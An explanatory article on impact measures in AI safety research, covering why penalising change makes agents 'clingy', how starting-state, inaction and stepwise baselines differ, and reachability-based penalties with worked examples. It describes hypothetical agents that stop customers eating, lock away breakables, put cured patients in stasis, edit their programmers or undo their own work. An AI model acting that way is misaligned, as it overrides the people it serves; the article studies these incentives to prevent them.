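# Clinginess in AI impact measures: why penalising change makes an agent stop others from acting, and how counterfactual baselines respond

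## What is an impact measure, and what does it compare?

An impact measure is a penalty that designers add to an AI agent's reward to discourage it from changing the world more than its task needs. AI safety researchers took up the idea in the 2010s because a designer can usually describe the task but can hardly describe everything the agent should leave alone while doing it. Simple versions of the penalty can cause clinginess, where an agent penalised for every change may start preventing changes that other people would make. Whether that happens depends mostly on what the penalty compares the world with.

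### The vase problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration of the problem. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, even when it is working as designed. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so keeping it intact isn't worth even a second's delay to the robot.

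Subtracting points for a broken vase doesn't stop the robot from shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and a designer who adds penalties for those will have missed something else. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, connect this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI. A full description of an action has to cover what stays the same as well as what changes, and the list of things that should stay the same has no natural end.

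Penalising change in general might work for two reasons. Side effects are similar across tasks (knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot is painting or cleaning), so one penalty could serve many agents. People have also arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to make things worse than better. Neither reason is conclusive, but together they make a penalty on change a plausible substitute for the impossible task of listing every bad side effect.

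Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, defined a side effect in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP as an impact on the environment that the agent does not need for its objective. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot can walk round it. A robot cook has to break eggs to make an omelette, so breaking them is not a side effect, and a penalty that prevented it would be useless.

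*HarvestBench* (2026) tests for the same problem in agents that run on large language models. It measures whether they will take a detour that uses extra fuel to avoid killing animals, when their instructions never mention the animals, just as the robot's never mention the vase.

### The penalised reward

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error to collect points. At each time step the agent receives the *state*, a description of the world at that moment, and picks an *action*, which helps determine the next state. The *reward* is the number of points it gets for that step. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each possible action. The goal of training is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time, and a *discount factor*,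 a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 ten steps from now counts as about 35.

The *no-op*, the action of doing nothing for one time step, matters more here than in most of reinforcement learning. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) define it in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

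With those terms, they write the reward that the agent actually receives at time $t$ as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The penalty compares the resulting state, $s_{t+1}$, with a *baseline* state, $s'_{t+1}$. The *deviation measure*, $d$, turns the difference between the two into a number, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much is subtracted from the task reward for each unit of deviation.

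A flat prohibition would be simpler than a penalty, and engineers often use one when they know exactly what the agent must avoid, but it is too rigid as a general rule against side effects. "Never do anything that makes the starting state unreachable" would forbid making the omelette, however much the designer wants one. A penalty lets the agent accept a side effect when the task reward is large enough, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the side effect counts against that reward.

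For example, suppose one agent earns 50 points for crossing a room and loses 1 point per step. The straight path takes 4 steps and breaks a vase, while the path round the vase takes 6. Another agent earns 50 points for making a two-egg omelette and nothing for leaving the kitchen as it is. The deviation measure counts broken objects, so the vase adds 1 and the eggs add 2. The formula applies the penalty at every step, but here it applies once, at the end of the task, to keep the arithmetic short. Without a penalty, the first agent earns more by breaking the vase (46 points) than by going round it (44).

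| $\beta$ | Through the vase | Round the vase | Omelette | No omelette | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (too low) | 45 | 44 | 48 | 0 | Break the vase, make the omelette |
| 10 (suitable) | 36 | 44 | 30 | 0 | Spare the vase, make the omelette |
| 30 (too high) | 16 | 44 | −10 | 0 | Spare the vase, make nothing |

The agent behaves correctly in both rooms for any $\beta$ between 2 and 25. If $\beta$ is below 2, the penalty for breaking the vase is smaller than the two points saved by the shortcut, so the agent breaks it. If $\beta$ is above 25, the agent doesn't make the omelette because the penalty for breaking the eggs is larger than the reward.

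That range is comfortable only because the detour is short. If the path round the vase took 26 steps, the shortcut would save 22 points, and only a $\beta$ between 22 and 25 would work. A cautious designer who starts at 40 and lowers $\beta$ by ten at a time would go straight from 30, where the cook does nothing, to 20, where the vase breaks. Lindner and colleagues warn of this jump, and they credit Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's 2017 work on low-impact AI with the observation that the useful range can be very small and hard to find safely. If the detour took 30 steps, no single $\beta$ would work for both agents, at least while the deviation measure gives an egg the same weight as a vase.

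Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the penalty weight $\beta$ from 0.1 to 300 and kept whichever gave the best results on a score that was hidden from the agent and measured what the designers really wanted. This is a fair way to find out how well a penalty can work at its best, but it isn't a practical way to set $\beta$, because a designer who had such a score could simply train the agent on it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts during operation, and in return gets formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

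The trade-off between safety and usefulness appears in current systems. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do one another favours, some of which are traps that can harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among the traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%. The experimenters had specified the harm in advance, so this was not a general impact measure. Even so, part of the gain in safety came from reduced helpfulness, and a general penalty has less information with which to avoid that loss.

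### Baseline and deviation measure

The formula doesn't specify what to compare the world with or how to measure the difference. Krakovna and colleagues treat these as separate choices, which helps to locate faults.

If a deviation measure depends only on how hard it would be to return to the baseline state, an agent that breaks one vase receives the same maximum penalty as an agent that breaks a hundred, because neither can return. Changing the baseline doesn't fix this. Lindner and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which an AI controls a chemical plant and its penalty depends on the mass of waste released, compared with an idle plant. The agent then has a reason to prefer a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. The baseline is reasonable, but the measure counts the wrong thing, and tuning $\beta$ only moves the plant between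 standing idle and risking a toxic release.

In the LessWrong post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) explained that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what ought to happen. It is used to filter out effects that the agent did not cause. The term is easy to misread because in other parts of machine learning a baseline is a standard of performance to beat. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise says that research on side effects uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard for judging how well the agent did.

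Three baselines recur in the literature:

- The **starting-state baseline**, $s_0$, is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The **initial inaction baseline**, $s_t^{(0)}$, is the world as it would be now had the agent done nothing since it began.
- The **stepwise inaction baseline**, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the world as it would be now had the agent done nothing instead of its last action.

The number in brackets marks the moment from which the agent, in the imagined version of events, stops acting.

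Suppose an office robot starts at 12:00 and acts once a minute. At 12:04 a colleague drinks the coffee on the desk. At 12:06 the robot pushes a chair aside, and in the minute before 12:10 it lifts a box off the floor. At 12:10 the comparisons look like this:

| | Coffee | Chair | Box | Differences from the actual world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | Gone | Moved | Lifted | |
| Starting state | In the cup | In place | On the floor | Coffee, chair, box |
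| Initial inaction | Gone | In place | On the floor | Chair, box |
| Stepwise inaction | Gone | Moved | On the floor | Box |

Only the starting-state baseline penalises the robot for the coffee, which it never touched, and this penalty is the source of clinginess. Neither inaction baseline counts the coffee against the robot, though each has its own problems. The table assumes that the colleague would have drunk the coffee whatever the robot did.

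That assumption is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if some fact had been different. In this field the altered fact is nearly always the agent's own behaviour. The starting state involves no counterfactual, because it existed and the robot could have recorded it. But to work out how the office would have been at 12:10 without the robot, the agent needs a model of how the world behaves. For this reason, Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, list the predictive model as a third part of the problem, alongside the baseline and the measure. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of what follows from a no-op, which is possible in a small simulated grid.

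Naiff and Goel also distinguish questions about the past from questions about the future. Asking what the office would be like if the robot had never acted requires imagining a different past. Before the robot lifts the box, it can instead predict what would happen if it lifted the box and what would happen if it stood still. This is ordinary prediction of cause and effect, and the stepwise comparison can be made this way.

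### Two purposes

People have wanted impact measures for two rather different jobs.

One aim of an impact measure is to prevent ordinary damage by ordinary agents. Amodei and colleagues shared this aim. They thought that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion of accidents needlessly speculative, and preferred problems that were ready for experiments. The same aim now appears in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave. It includes a rule to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", with examples that include sending emails and deleting files. If a user asks for a clear-out of old promotional emails, the model should offer to archive them instead. The rule is in plain words, with no $\beta$ or formal baseline, so the model has to judge what the user would regard as a bad surprise.

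The other job of an impact measure is to limit a powerful agent whose goal is wrong. Naiff and Goel start from the hope that low impact is easier to instil in an AI than the full range of human values, and that it would rule out catastrophes because they are large changes. A particular worry is instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources or freedom from shutdown. Krakovna told AXRP that many of the feared outcomes could count as side effects. In the thought experiment about an AI that makes as many paperclips as possible, converting the Earth into paperclips is a side effect of the task.

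On that view, the vase and the catastrophe are the same problem at different sizes. Alex Turner, who developed one of the main deviation measures, disagreed in a comment on Vika's post. Turner works mainly on stopping catastrophic power-seeking, and considers preventing a superhuman agent's ordinary side effects a lost cause until power-seeking is solved. The two problems may also need different information. Turner expects that a clean solution to power-seeking would not require telling the agent what people care about, whereas avoiding every unwanted side effect would, because we can't work out how many pigeons are worth a cat from a neutral count of changes. A penalty on changes in the agent's own options would also miss a vase that breaks on the other side of the planet, since losing that vase barely affects what the agent can do.

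The distant vase is a failure of the measure if the goal is a careful household robot, but it may not matter if the goal is to keep a superhuman system from taking control. Good results also need to be judged against the goal. A penalty that keeps a simulated robot away from the crockery has passed a test of carefulness, but this is little evidence that it would restrain an agent clever enough to look for ways around it.

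## Why does penalising change make an agent stop what others do?

Under the starting-state baseline, the office robot loses points for as long as the coffee is missing from the cup, whoever drank it. The robot can avoid that loss only by making sure nobody drinks the coffee. It scores higher by moving the cup out of a colleague's reach if doing so loses fewer points than the missing coffee would.

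Amodei and colleagues described this fault in 2016, before it had a name. They saw that if the penalty is simply the distance between the present state and the initial one, the agent will resist change from any source, including other agents and nature. They also noted that the penalty depends on how the designer represents the world. If a spinning fan is represented as something that changes every instant, rather than as one constant thing, the agent has a reason to switch it off.

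Alex Turner introduced the term *clingy* in 2018 for an agent that stops other people, as well as itself, from having certain effects. The DeepMind papers on side effects call the resulting behaviour, such as taking the cup away, *interference*.

### Whitelisting

Turner encountered the problem in his own proposal, *whitelisting*. The designer lists the acceptable changes and penalises the agent for all others. If the designer omits an acceptable change, the agent misses an opportunity, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden changes could let it break a vase.

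The agent divides what it sees into objects and estimates the probability of each kind of thing an object might be, say 0.5 for a chair, 0.3 for a phone and 0.2 for a computer. When it looks again after acting, these probabilities will have shifted. The penalty is proportional to how much probability has moved from one kind to another, excluding moves the whitelist allows. The designer can build the whitelist by showing the agent examples of acceptable behaviour. Each entry works in one direction only, so allowing the agent to turn *a* into *b* doesn't allow the reverse.

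A whitelist of allowed changes catches some behaviour that a list of forbidden changes would probably miss. For example, an agent that has to find the shortest path of blue tiles can cheat by painting red tiles blue if it has a can of blue paint. The agent is penalised for each tile it paints unless the whitelist includes turning red tiles blue.

Now suppose a robot gives an object a 0.95 chance of being a vase and a 0.05 chance of being a heap of shards. A child knocks the object off the table, and when the robot next looks, the two probabilities have swapped. A probability of 0.9 has moved from "vase" to "shards", which the whitelist doesn't allow, so the robot receives a penalty. The penalty would be the same if the robot had knocked the vase over itself, because the calculation uses the robot's beliefs about the object before and after the change, and those beliefs don't include who caused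 it.

Turner also sketched a version without fixed kinds of object. The agent represents each object as a point in a space that it has learned, where similar things lie close together, and it scores a change from $z_1$ to $z_2$ by the distance to the nearest approved change:

$$\min_{(z_{\text{start}},\, z_{\text{end}}) \,\in\, \text{whitelist}} \big[\, d(z_1, z_{\text{start}}) + d(z_2, z_{\text{end}}) \,\big]$$

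Here $d$ is ordinary distance in that space. An agent allowed to paint tiles blue would get only a small penalty for painting one green, which is more sensible than the full penalty. But the formula still compares only the object before and after, so it still penalises the robot for the child's accident.

Clinginess can appear whenever the baseline leaves out what other people would have done anyway. Whitelisting has this problem even though it compares each moment with the one before, rather than with the starting state.

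Clinginess is also a serious fault in a safeguard, because it gives even an agent whose goals were already fine a reason to restrain the people around it.

### The forest fire

The natural repair is to make the agent pay only for what it causes. Turner doubted that anyone could draw that line cleanly, and explained why with a small forest fire in California. Suppose that a person:

- starts the fire directly and in plain view;
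- does something that starts it later, or some distance away;
- persuades somebody else to start it, on purpose;
- provokes somebody into starting it, without meaning to but perhaps foreseeably;
- sets off a fairly complicated chain of events that convinces somebody to start it;
- does some trivial thing whose consequences spread, by the butterfly effect, until a fire breaks out or somebody decides to light one.

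Most people would hold the person responsible in the cases at the top of the list but not in those at the bottom. Turner suggested that uncertainty explains much of this judgement. Nobody can trace a passing remark to a fire months later, so we regard the fire as outside our control.

An agent that predicts well doesn't have this excuse. If it knows that one action leads to a burnt forest and another doesn't, then by taking the first it has in a plain sense chosen the fire, even if many other people's decisions come in between. The better the agent predicts, the more of what other people do counts as its own effect. In the limit, it should take precautions against everybody. Turner had no answer to this at the time and considered it a gap in impact measures generally, including his own.

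So a penalty can produce clinginess in two ways. It can ignore what caused a change, as whitelisting does, or it can follow chains of cause and effect so far that the agent is penalised for other people's choices. Ignoring causes is the cruder mistake, and researchers have illustrated it with small examples and defined it formally.

### Stasis

Preventing other people's changes one at a time is a lot of work. Turner worried that, depending on the size of the penalty relative to the task reward, the easiest plan might be to put everything relevant into some kind of protected stasis and then do the task.

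Stopping others from acting could raise a robot's score. Suppose a family breaks something once a week, and the household robot loses 10 points each time. If it locks away everything breakable, it takes a one-time penalty of 100 points for the effort. The robot recovers that in ten weeks and is 420 points ahead after a year. The longer the robot expects to be in service, the more drastic the measures worth taking.

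In Turner's example, an agent has the task of curing the sick, and its whitelist allows cures. But people who recover live longer and break more things, and a clingy agent is penalised for each thing they break. He expected such an agent to cure its patients and then put them in stasis, which would earn the full task reward and avoid the later penalties. He thought, however, that the problem might not arise if the agent's goal were nearly right and the penalty had a suitable weight.

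Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, lists "stasis incentives" among the foreseeable difficulties with low-impact AI. A naive impact measure may be lowest in a very strange outcome, such as one where all the matter in the universe is frozen. The entry also describes an AI that edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing, and an AI that spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies near its expected course. In both cases, impact is measured against a world where the AI stayed idle, so a better baseline may not be enough to remove stasis incentives. These thought experiments involve an enormously powerful agent, but a household robot could still obstruct people in smaller ways, such as by locking a cupboard.

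### Idle agents and agents that undo their own work

Two other faults resemble clinginess. One is that the agent does nothing. Lindner and colleagues call the pressure to do nothing an *inaction incentive*, and trace it to environments that are very sensitive to ordinary actions. Walking across a field eventually changes the weather. If the deviation measure includes the weather, every step counts as a large impact, so the agent stays where it is. Lowering $\beta$ until it moves again may also let it do real damage, because the measure doesn't distinguish a harmless shift in the weather from a serious side effect. Better prediction makes this fault worse too, since the agent foresees more of the consequences of each step.

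The idle agent is useless, but it leaves people alone. A clingy agent can be extremely busy. Arbital describes an AI that might respond to the same chaotic weather by building a weather-control system, so that at least its later actions won't disturb anything. Under the same penalty, an agent too weak to control the weather would do nothing.

The other fault is *offsetting*, in which the agent reverses its own effects. For instance, it might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward and then put the vase back. A clingy agent, by contrast, prevents changes that would have happened without it.

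### Two measures built on reachability

To see exactly where the incentive comes from, we need a definite deviation measure. Two of the common ones start from *reachability*, which expresses how easily the agent can get from one state, $x$, to another, $y$:

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;\,y)}\big]$$

$N_\pi(x; y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state three steps away has a reachability of $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. Without discounting or randomness, reachability is 1 if the agent can get to the state and 0 if it can't.

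*Unreachability* measures how hard it has become to return to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t;\, s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t;\, s'_t)$$

This is the measure that can't tell one broken vase from a hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, proposed to look at every possible state instead of only the baseline. Their *relative reachability*, in the averaged form that later work uses, is

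$$d_{RR}(s_t;\, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t;\, s) - R(s_t;\, s),\; 0\big)$$

For each state $s$ in the set of states $S$, the formula measures how much harder $s$ is to reach from the agent's current state than from the baseline, then averages the results over all states. The "max" with 0 ignores states that have become easier to reach, so an agent can't offset closing one option by opening another.

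Two vases have four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Without discounting, breaking the first vase makes two of the four unreachable (both intact, and only the second broken), so relative reachability is 0.5. Breaking the second as well makes a third state unreachable and raises relative reachability to 0.75. Unreachability is 1 in both cases.

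### Sushi on a conveyor belt

Relative reachability is the better of the two at grading damage, but with the starting-state baseline it also gives an agent a reason to take food away from a customer.

Krakovna and colleagues set the example in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves one place along the belt after each of the robot's actions, and if it reaches the end, a customer eats it. The robot has an errand elsewhere in the room and earns nothing for touching the dish. According to an article from the Future of Life Institute, the designers built this small simulated world to expose bad incentives that a penalty might introduce, and a robot with no penalty would behave correctly in it. The penalty is therefore the cause if the robot interferes with the dish.

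Suppose the measure averages over ten states of the restaurant, six with the sushi intact and four with it eaten. At the start the robot can bring about all ten, because it can move the dish or let it travel on to the customer. There is no discounting, and $\beta$ is 10.

If the customer eats, only the four "eaten" states remain within reach. The robot has lost six of the ten states, so relative reachability is 0.6 and the robot is penalised $10 \times 0.6 = 6$ points at every step from then on. If the robot takes the dish off the belt, it receives no penalty because all ten states remain within reach. The six intact states are still available, and the robot can reach the four "eaten" ones by putting the dish back at any time and letting the customer eat.

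| | States still reachable | Relative reachability | Cost per step | Unreachability | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer eats | 4 of 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| The robot removes the dish | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

If the robot stays at work for twenty steps after the meal, the meal lowers its score by 120 points. It would therefore abandon an errand worth 50 points to guard the fish if it had time for only one of them.

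Lowering $\beta$ doesn't help much. If removing the dish takes two extra steps, at a point each, and the meal adds a penalty of $12\beta$ over the same twenty steps, the robot gains by interfering unless $\beta$ falls below about 0.17. At that weight, the robot would also put six in ten states out of reach through its own clumsiness to save two steps. The measure scores the customer's meal and the robot's damage on the same scale, so no choice of $\beta$ can penalise the damage without also penalising the meal.

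In the two right-hand columns of the table, unreachability gives the robot no reason to interfere, even though it uses the same faulty baseline. The robot can never restore the exact starting arrangement, because the belt has moved on and, in this example, the robot can't put the dish back upstream. (The ten states leave that arrangement out for the same reason. Including it would add an equal amount to the penalty for both outcomes.) Unreachability is therefore at its maximum of 1 whatever the robot does, so it can't favour one choice over another. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of DeepMind's work on these measures, compares the result to a movement penalty, which is a fixed penalty for each step, and says that unreachability avoids interference "arguably, for the wrong reason".

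The escape is also fragile. If the same dish is on a table, the robot can pick it up and later set it down on the same spot. The starting state then stays reachable as long as the sushi is intact, so unreachability is 0 if the robot guards the dish and 1 if the customer eats it. The robot again has an incentive to stop the customer from eating, and at 10 points a step that incentive is stronger than before.

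### A formal test

The sushi case relies on our judgement that the robot should leave the dish alone. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) replaces that judgement with a definition. It defines interference as any departure from a *baseline policy*, $\pi'$, for a purpose other than the task. The baseline policy is a default way of behaving, such as doing nothing.

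To isolate that purpose, set the task reward to zero. The agent now receives only its *auxiliary reward*, $r_{\text{aux}}$, which is whatever the designer added to discourage side effects (a penalty is a negative auxiliary reward). The value of a policy $\pi$ from the initial state $s_0$ is the discounted sum of that reward alone:

$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\Big]$$

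There is an *interference incentive* if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ does better than the default:

$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

An agent with nothing to gain from a task should have no reason to depart from the default. If another policy scores higher, the impact penalty is the reason. In the restaurant, over the twenty steps after the meal, doing nothing scores −120 under relative reachability and removing the dish scores 0, so the agent has an incentive to remove the dish. Under unreachability both score −200, so it has no such incentive.

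Krakovna and colleagues worked through the smallest possible case, which has two states. The world starts in $x_0$. Action $a$ moves it irreversibly to $x_1$, and action $b$ keeps it in $x_0$. The default policy always chooses $a$. For example, $x_0$ could mean that the food is on the plate, $x_1$ that somebody has eaten it, and $b$ that the agent holds on to the plate.

The auxiliary reward in this example is not a distance from a baseline. It pays the agent for being able to carry out a possible future task, on the reasoning that side effects matter because we may want something else done later in the same place. Task 0 is to reach $x_0$ and task 1 is to reach $x_1$. At each step the agent receives

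$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\,(1-\gamma)\,\big[F(0)\,V_0(s) + F(1)\,V_1(s)\big]$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next and $V_i(s)$ is how well the agent could do on it from state $s$. The factor $1-\gamma$ is the chance that the current task ends at this step and the next one begins. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and let the two tasks be equally likely.

In $x_0$, task 0 is already complete and worth 1. Task 1 is one step away and worth 0.9. The average is 0.95, so the agent receives a reward of $0.095\beta$ for each step in $x_0$. In $x_1$, task 1 is worth 1 and task 0 is impossible, so the average is 0.5 and the reward is $0.05\beta$ per step.

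Both policies start in $x_0$ and receive the same $0.095\beta$ there, so only the later steps affect the comparison. The discount weights for those steps ($0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots$) add up to 9. Holding on to the plate yields $9 \times 0.095\beta = 0.855\beta$, and not interfering yields $9 \times 0.05\beta = 0.45\beta$. Interfering therefore yields almost twice as much for any positive $\beta$, because $\beta$ multiplies both totals.

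The result also hardly depends on the tasks being equally likely. The incentive exists whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, it disappears only if the task that needs an empty plate is at least ten times as likely as the task that needs a full one. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the empty-plate task must be at least a hundred times as likely.

The asymmetry comes from irreversibility. An agent in $x_0$ can move to $x_1$ in one step at any time, but an agent in $x_1$ can never return to $x_0$. An agent rewarded for keeping options open therefore benefits from delaying other people's irreversible acts for as long as it can, and many ordinary acts, such as eating, spending money and signing a contract, are irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues expect the same problem with *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future state, because maximising it would discourage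 irreversible damage but encourage interference.

The definition is narrow on purpose and leaves out whether the event the agent prevents is good. If the sushi were poisoned, an agent whose penalty led it to take the dish away would still count as interfering. A designer who wants the agent to rescue people should make that part of the task. The test also doesn't reliably detect offsetting, because an agent with no task reward may never cause the effect that it would later undo.

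### Where only the agent changes things

The starting-state baseline does no harm in one kind of world, where nothing changes unless the agent changes it. An idle agent then leaves everything as it was, so the starting state and the initial inaction baseline are the same at every moment, $s_t^{(0)} = s_0$, and doing nothing incurs no penalty. Neither reachability measure can be negative, so no policy can incur a lower penalty than doing nothing, and by the formal test there is no interference incentive.

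Some earlier research assumed such a world. In one line of work on safe training, a robot learns its task alongside a *reset policy*, a way of getting back to where it started, and earns reward for keeping that return possible. Krakovna and colleagues accept that this deals with side effects when the agent is the only source of irreversible change and the task requires none, conditions that a robot arm alone at a bench may come close to meeting.

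A test in a world where only the agent acts can't reveal clinginess. A designer who tests a penalty on a lone robot pushing boxes will see it spare the furniture, but won't learn how it would treat a customer. Turner thought that whitelisting came close to what one would want for an agent on its own, but the difficulty arose when other people were involved.

Few researchers now defend the starting state as a baseline for general use. Naiff and Goel drop it from their review after one paragraph because the stagnation it encourages seems undesirable in the real world. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) rejects it because it may penalise changes the agent didn't cause. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, the baseline in research on side effects is now often a scenario in which the agent does not act.

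## Does comparing with a world where the agent did nothing solve the problem?

Comparing the actual world with the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing removes the agent's reason to stop other people from acting. If a customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, an empty plate matches the baseline and the robot loses no points. But the agent's task is also left undone in the baseline, so finishing it counts as a change, and the agent can gain by undoing its own work.

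### An AI that nobody switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, developed the comparison as a safeguard for very powerful AI. A weak AI told to filter spam sorts messages, but a powerful one could achieve the same goal by shutting down the internet. Instead of listing everything such an AI must not do, they gave it a utility function, a score that the AI tries to make as high as possible:

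$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here $u$ scores the task, $R$ is the penalty for impact, and $\mu$ has the same role as $\beta$. The task score is bounded, and the AI can get close to the maximum without much difficulty, while $R$ is unbounded. If the task score were also unbounded, the AI might accept an enormous impact in exchange for an enormous amount of spam filtering.

The penalty compares the actual world with one in which the AI never came on. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted this other world to be a real possibility, so they imagined sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ is the event that the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ is the event that the gas blocks it. The AI estimates what the future would probably look like in each case and tries to keep the two futures similar.

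"Close" needs a definition, because any action at all moves atoms around. One of their proposals describes the world by billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. For each combination of values, $V_w$, the AI compares two probabilities:

$$R = \max_w \big|\, P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \,\big|$$

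If some combination has a 2% chance with the AI off and a 5% chance with it on, $R$ is at least 0.03. The hope is that an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing many of these quantities.

Using probabilities also avoids penalising the AI for effects that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast on the day of a very close election, and the voter picks Alice over Bob partly because of this. The breakfast changed the result, but as far as anyone could tell beforehand, it hardly changed Alice's chances, so $R$ stays small.

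People may react to learning that an AI is running, however carefully it behaves, and this complicates the comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest sealing the AI in a box, mainly so that nobody outside can see whether it is on. They mention another difficulty in a footnote. If the signal that switches the AI on is blocked in the comparison world, the designers there would probably just try again. That world would then contain the same AI a few minutes later, doing much the same things, so even a drastic plan might look low impact by comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that another technique could make the AI disregard those later attempts, but they don't work it out.

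### No-ops from the first step

Research on reinforcement learning uses a simpler version, the initial inaction baseline, in which the agent is on but chooses the no-op at every step. In the notation of Naiff and Goel,

$$s_t^{(0)} = T_\varnothing^{\,t}(s_0)$$

where $T_\varnothing$ turns a state into the next one when the agent does nothing, and the $t$ means applying it $t$ times. For a system that produces text, they suggest that the no-op could be an empty string.

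A no-op baseline differs slightly from one where the agent was never deployed because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. For example, an idle robot can block a doorway. The no-op baseline includes the blocked doorway, so the robot isn't penalised for it.

We can now recount the reachable states in the sushi example, with the same ten states and no discounting. Under the starting-state baseline, the robot received a penalty of $0.6\beta$ at every step for the customer's meal. The new baseline changes as the belt moves, and once the customer would have eaten, only the four "eaten" states are reachable from it. The calculation assumes that the customer would eat regardless of what the robot did.

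| | States reachable now | States reachable from the baseline | Penalty if only losses count | Penalty if all differences count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer eats | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot removes the dish | 10 | 4 | 0 | $0.6\beta$ per step |

The meal no longer incurs a penalty, so the robot gains nothing by taking the dish away. Doing nothing already incurred no penalty in worlds where only the agent changes things. With the new baseline, this is true in any world without randomness, because an idle robot matches the baseline at every step. In these worlds, the robot therefore has no incentive to interfere under any deviation measure that can't go below zero.

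But removing the dish also incurs no penalty if the measure counts only losses, as relative reachability does. A robot that takes the dish can still reach six states that it would otherwise have lost. So the baseline removes the incentive to interfere but doesn't always discourage interference. If the dish were in the robot's way, the robot would push it aside to save a single step. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues saw a robot occasionally knock the sushi off the belt by accident. The robot then had no incentive to put the sushi back.

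Discounting adds a small penalty, because a robot that has removed the dish needs a few more steps to bring about the "eaten" states. Krakovna and colleagues worked through a version of the restaurant with five states, two of them "eaten". With $\gamma = 0.9$, removing the dish lowers the reachability of one "eaten" state from 1 to 0.81 and of the other from 0.9 to 0.729. Averaged over the five states, the penalty is about $0.07\beta$ per step, roughly an eighth of what it would be if all differences counted.

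Counting all differences would protect the customer better. Krakovna and colleagues argued against it because it penalises the agent as much for preventing an irreversible event as for causing one. A robot would lose as many points for catching a falling vase as for pushing one off a shelf, even if catching the vase were its task.

### The reference agent

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues built the same protection into a reward for keeping possible later tasks achievable. On its own, this reward gave the agent in their two-state example a reason to hold on to the plate. To counter this, they added a filter that removes the value of any later task that would have become impossible by default.

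The filter uses an imaginary second agent, the *reference agent*. Suppose the real agent has spent $T$ steps on its current task and is in state $s_T$. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The reference agent starts from $s_0$, follows the baseline policy for the same $T$ steps and arrives at $s'_T$.
2. The method draws a possible later task $i$, which is to reach some goal state $g_i$. In the simplest version, every state is equally likely to be the goal.
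3. Both agents head for $g_i$ by the quickest route, and whichever arrives first waits for the other.
4. The task pays 1 point when both have arrived, discounted by the number of steps that took.

The value of the later task therefore depends on the slower of the two agents. In a world without chance it is

$$V_i(s_T, s'_T) = \gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\; N_i(s'_T))}$$

where $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps from state $s$ to the goal. If the reference agent can never reach the goal, the value is 0 whatever the real agent does, so the real agent gains nothing by keeping that option open. If the real agent has made the goal harder to reach than it would have been by default, it becomes the slower one and loses value. It still has a reason to avoid doing damage.

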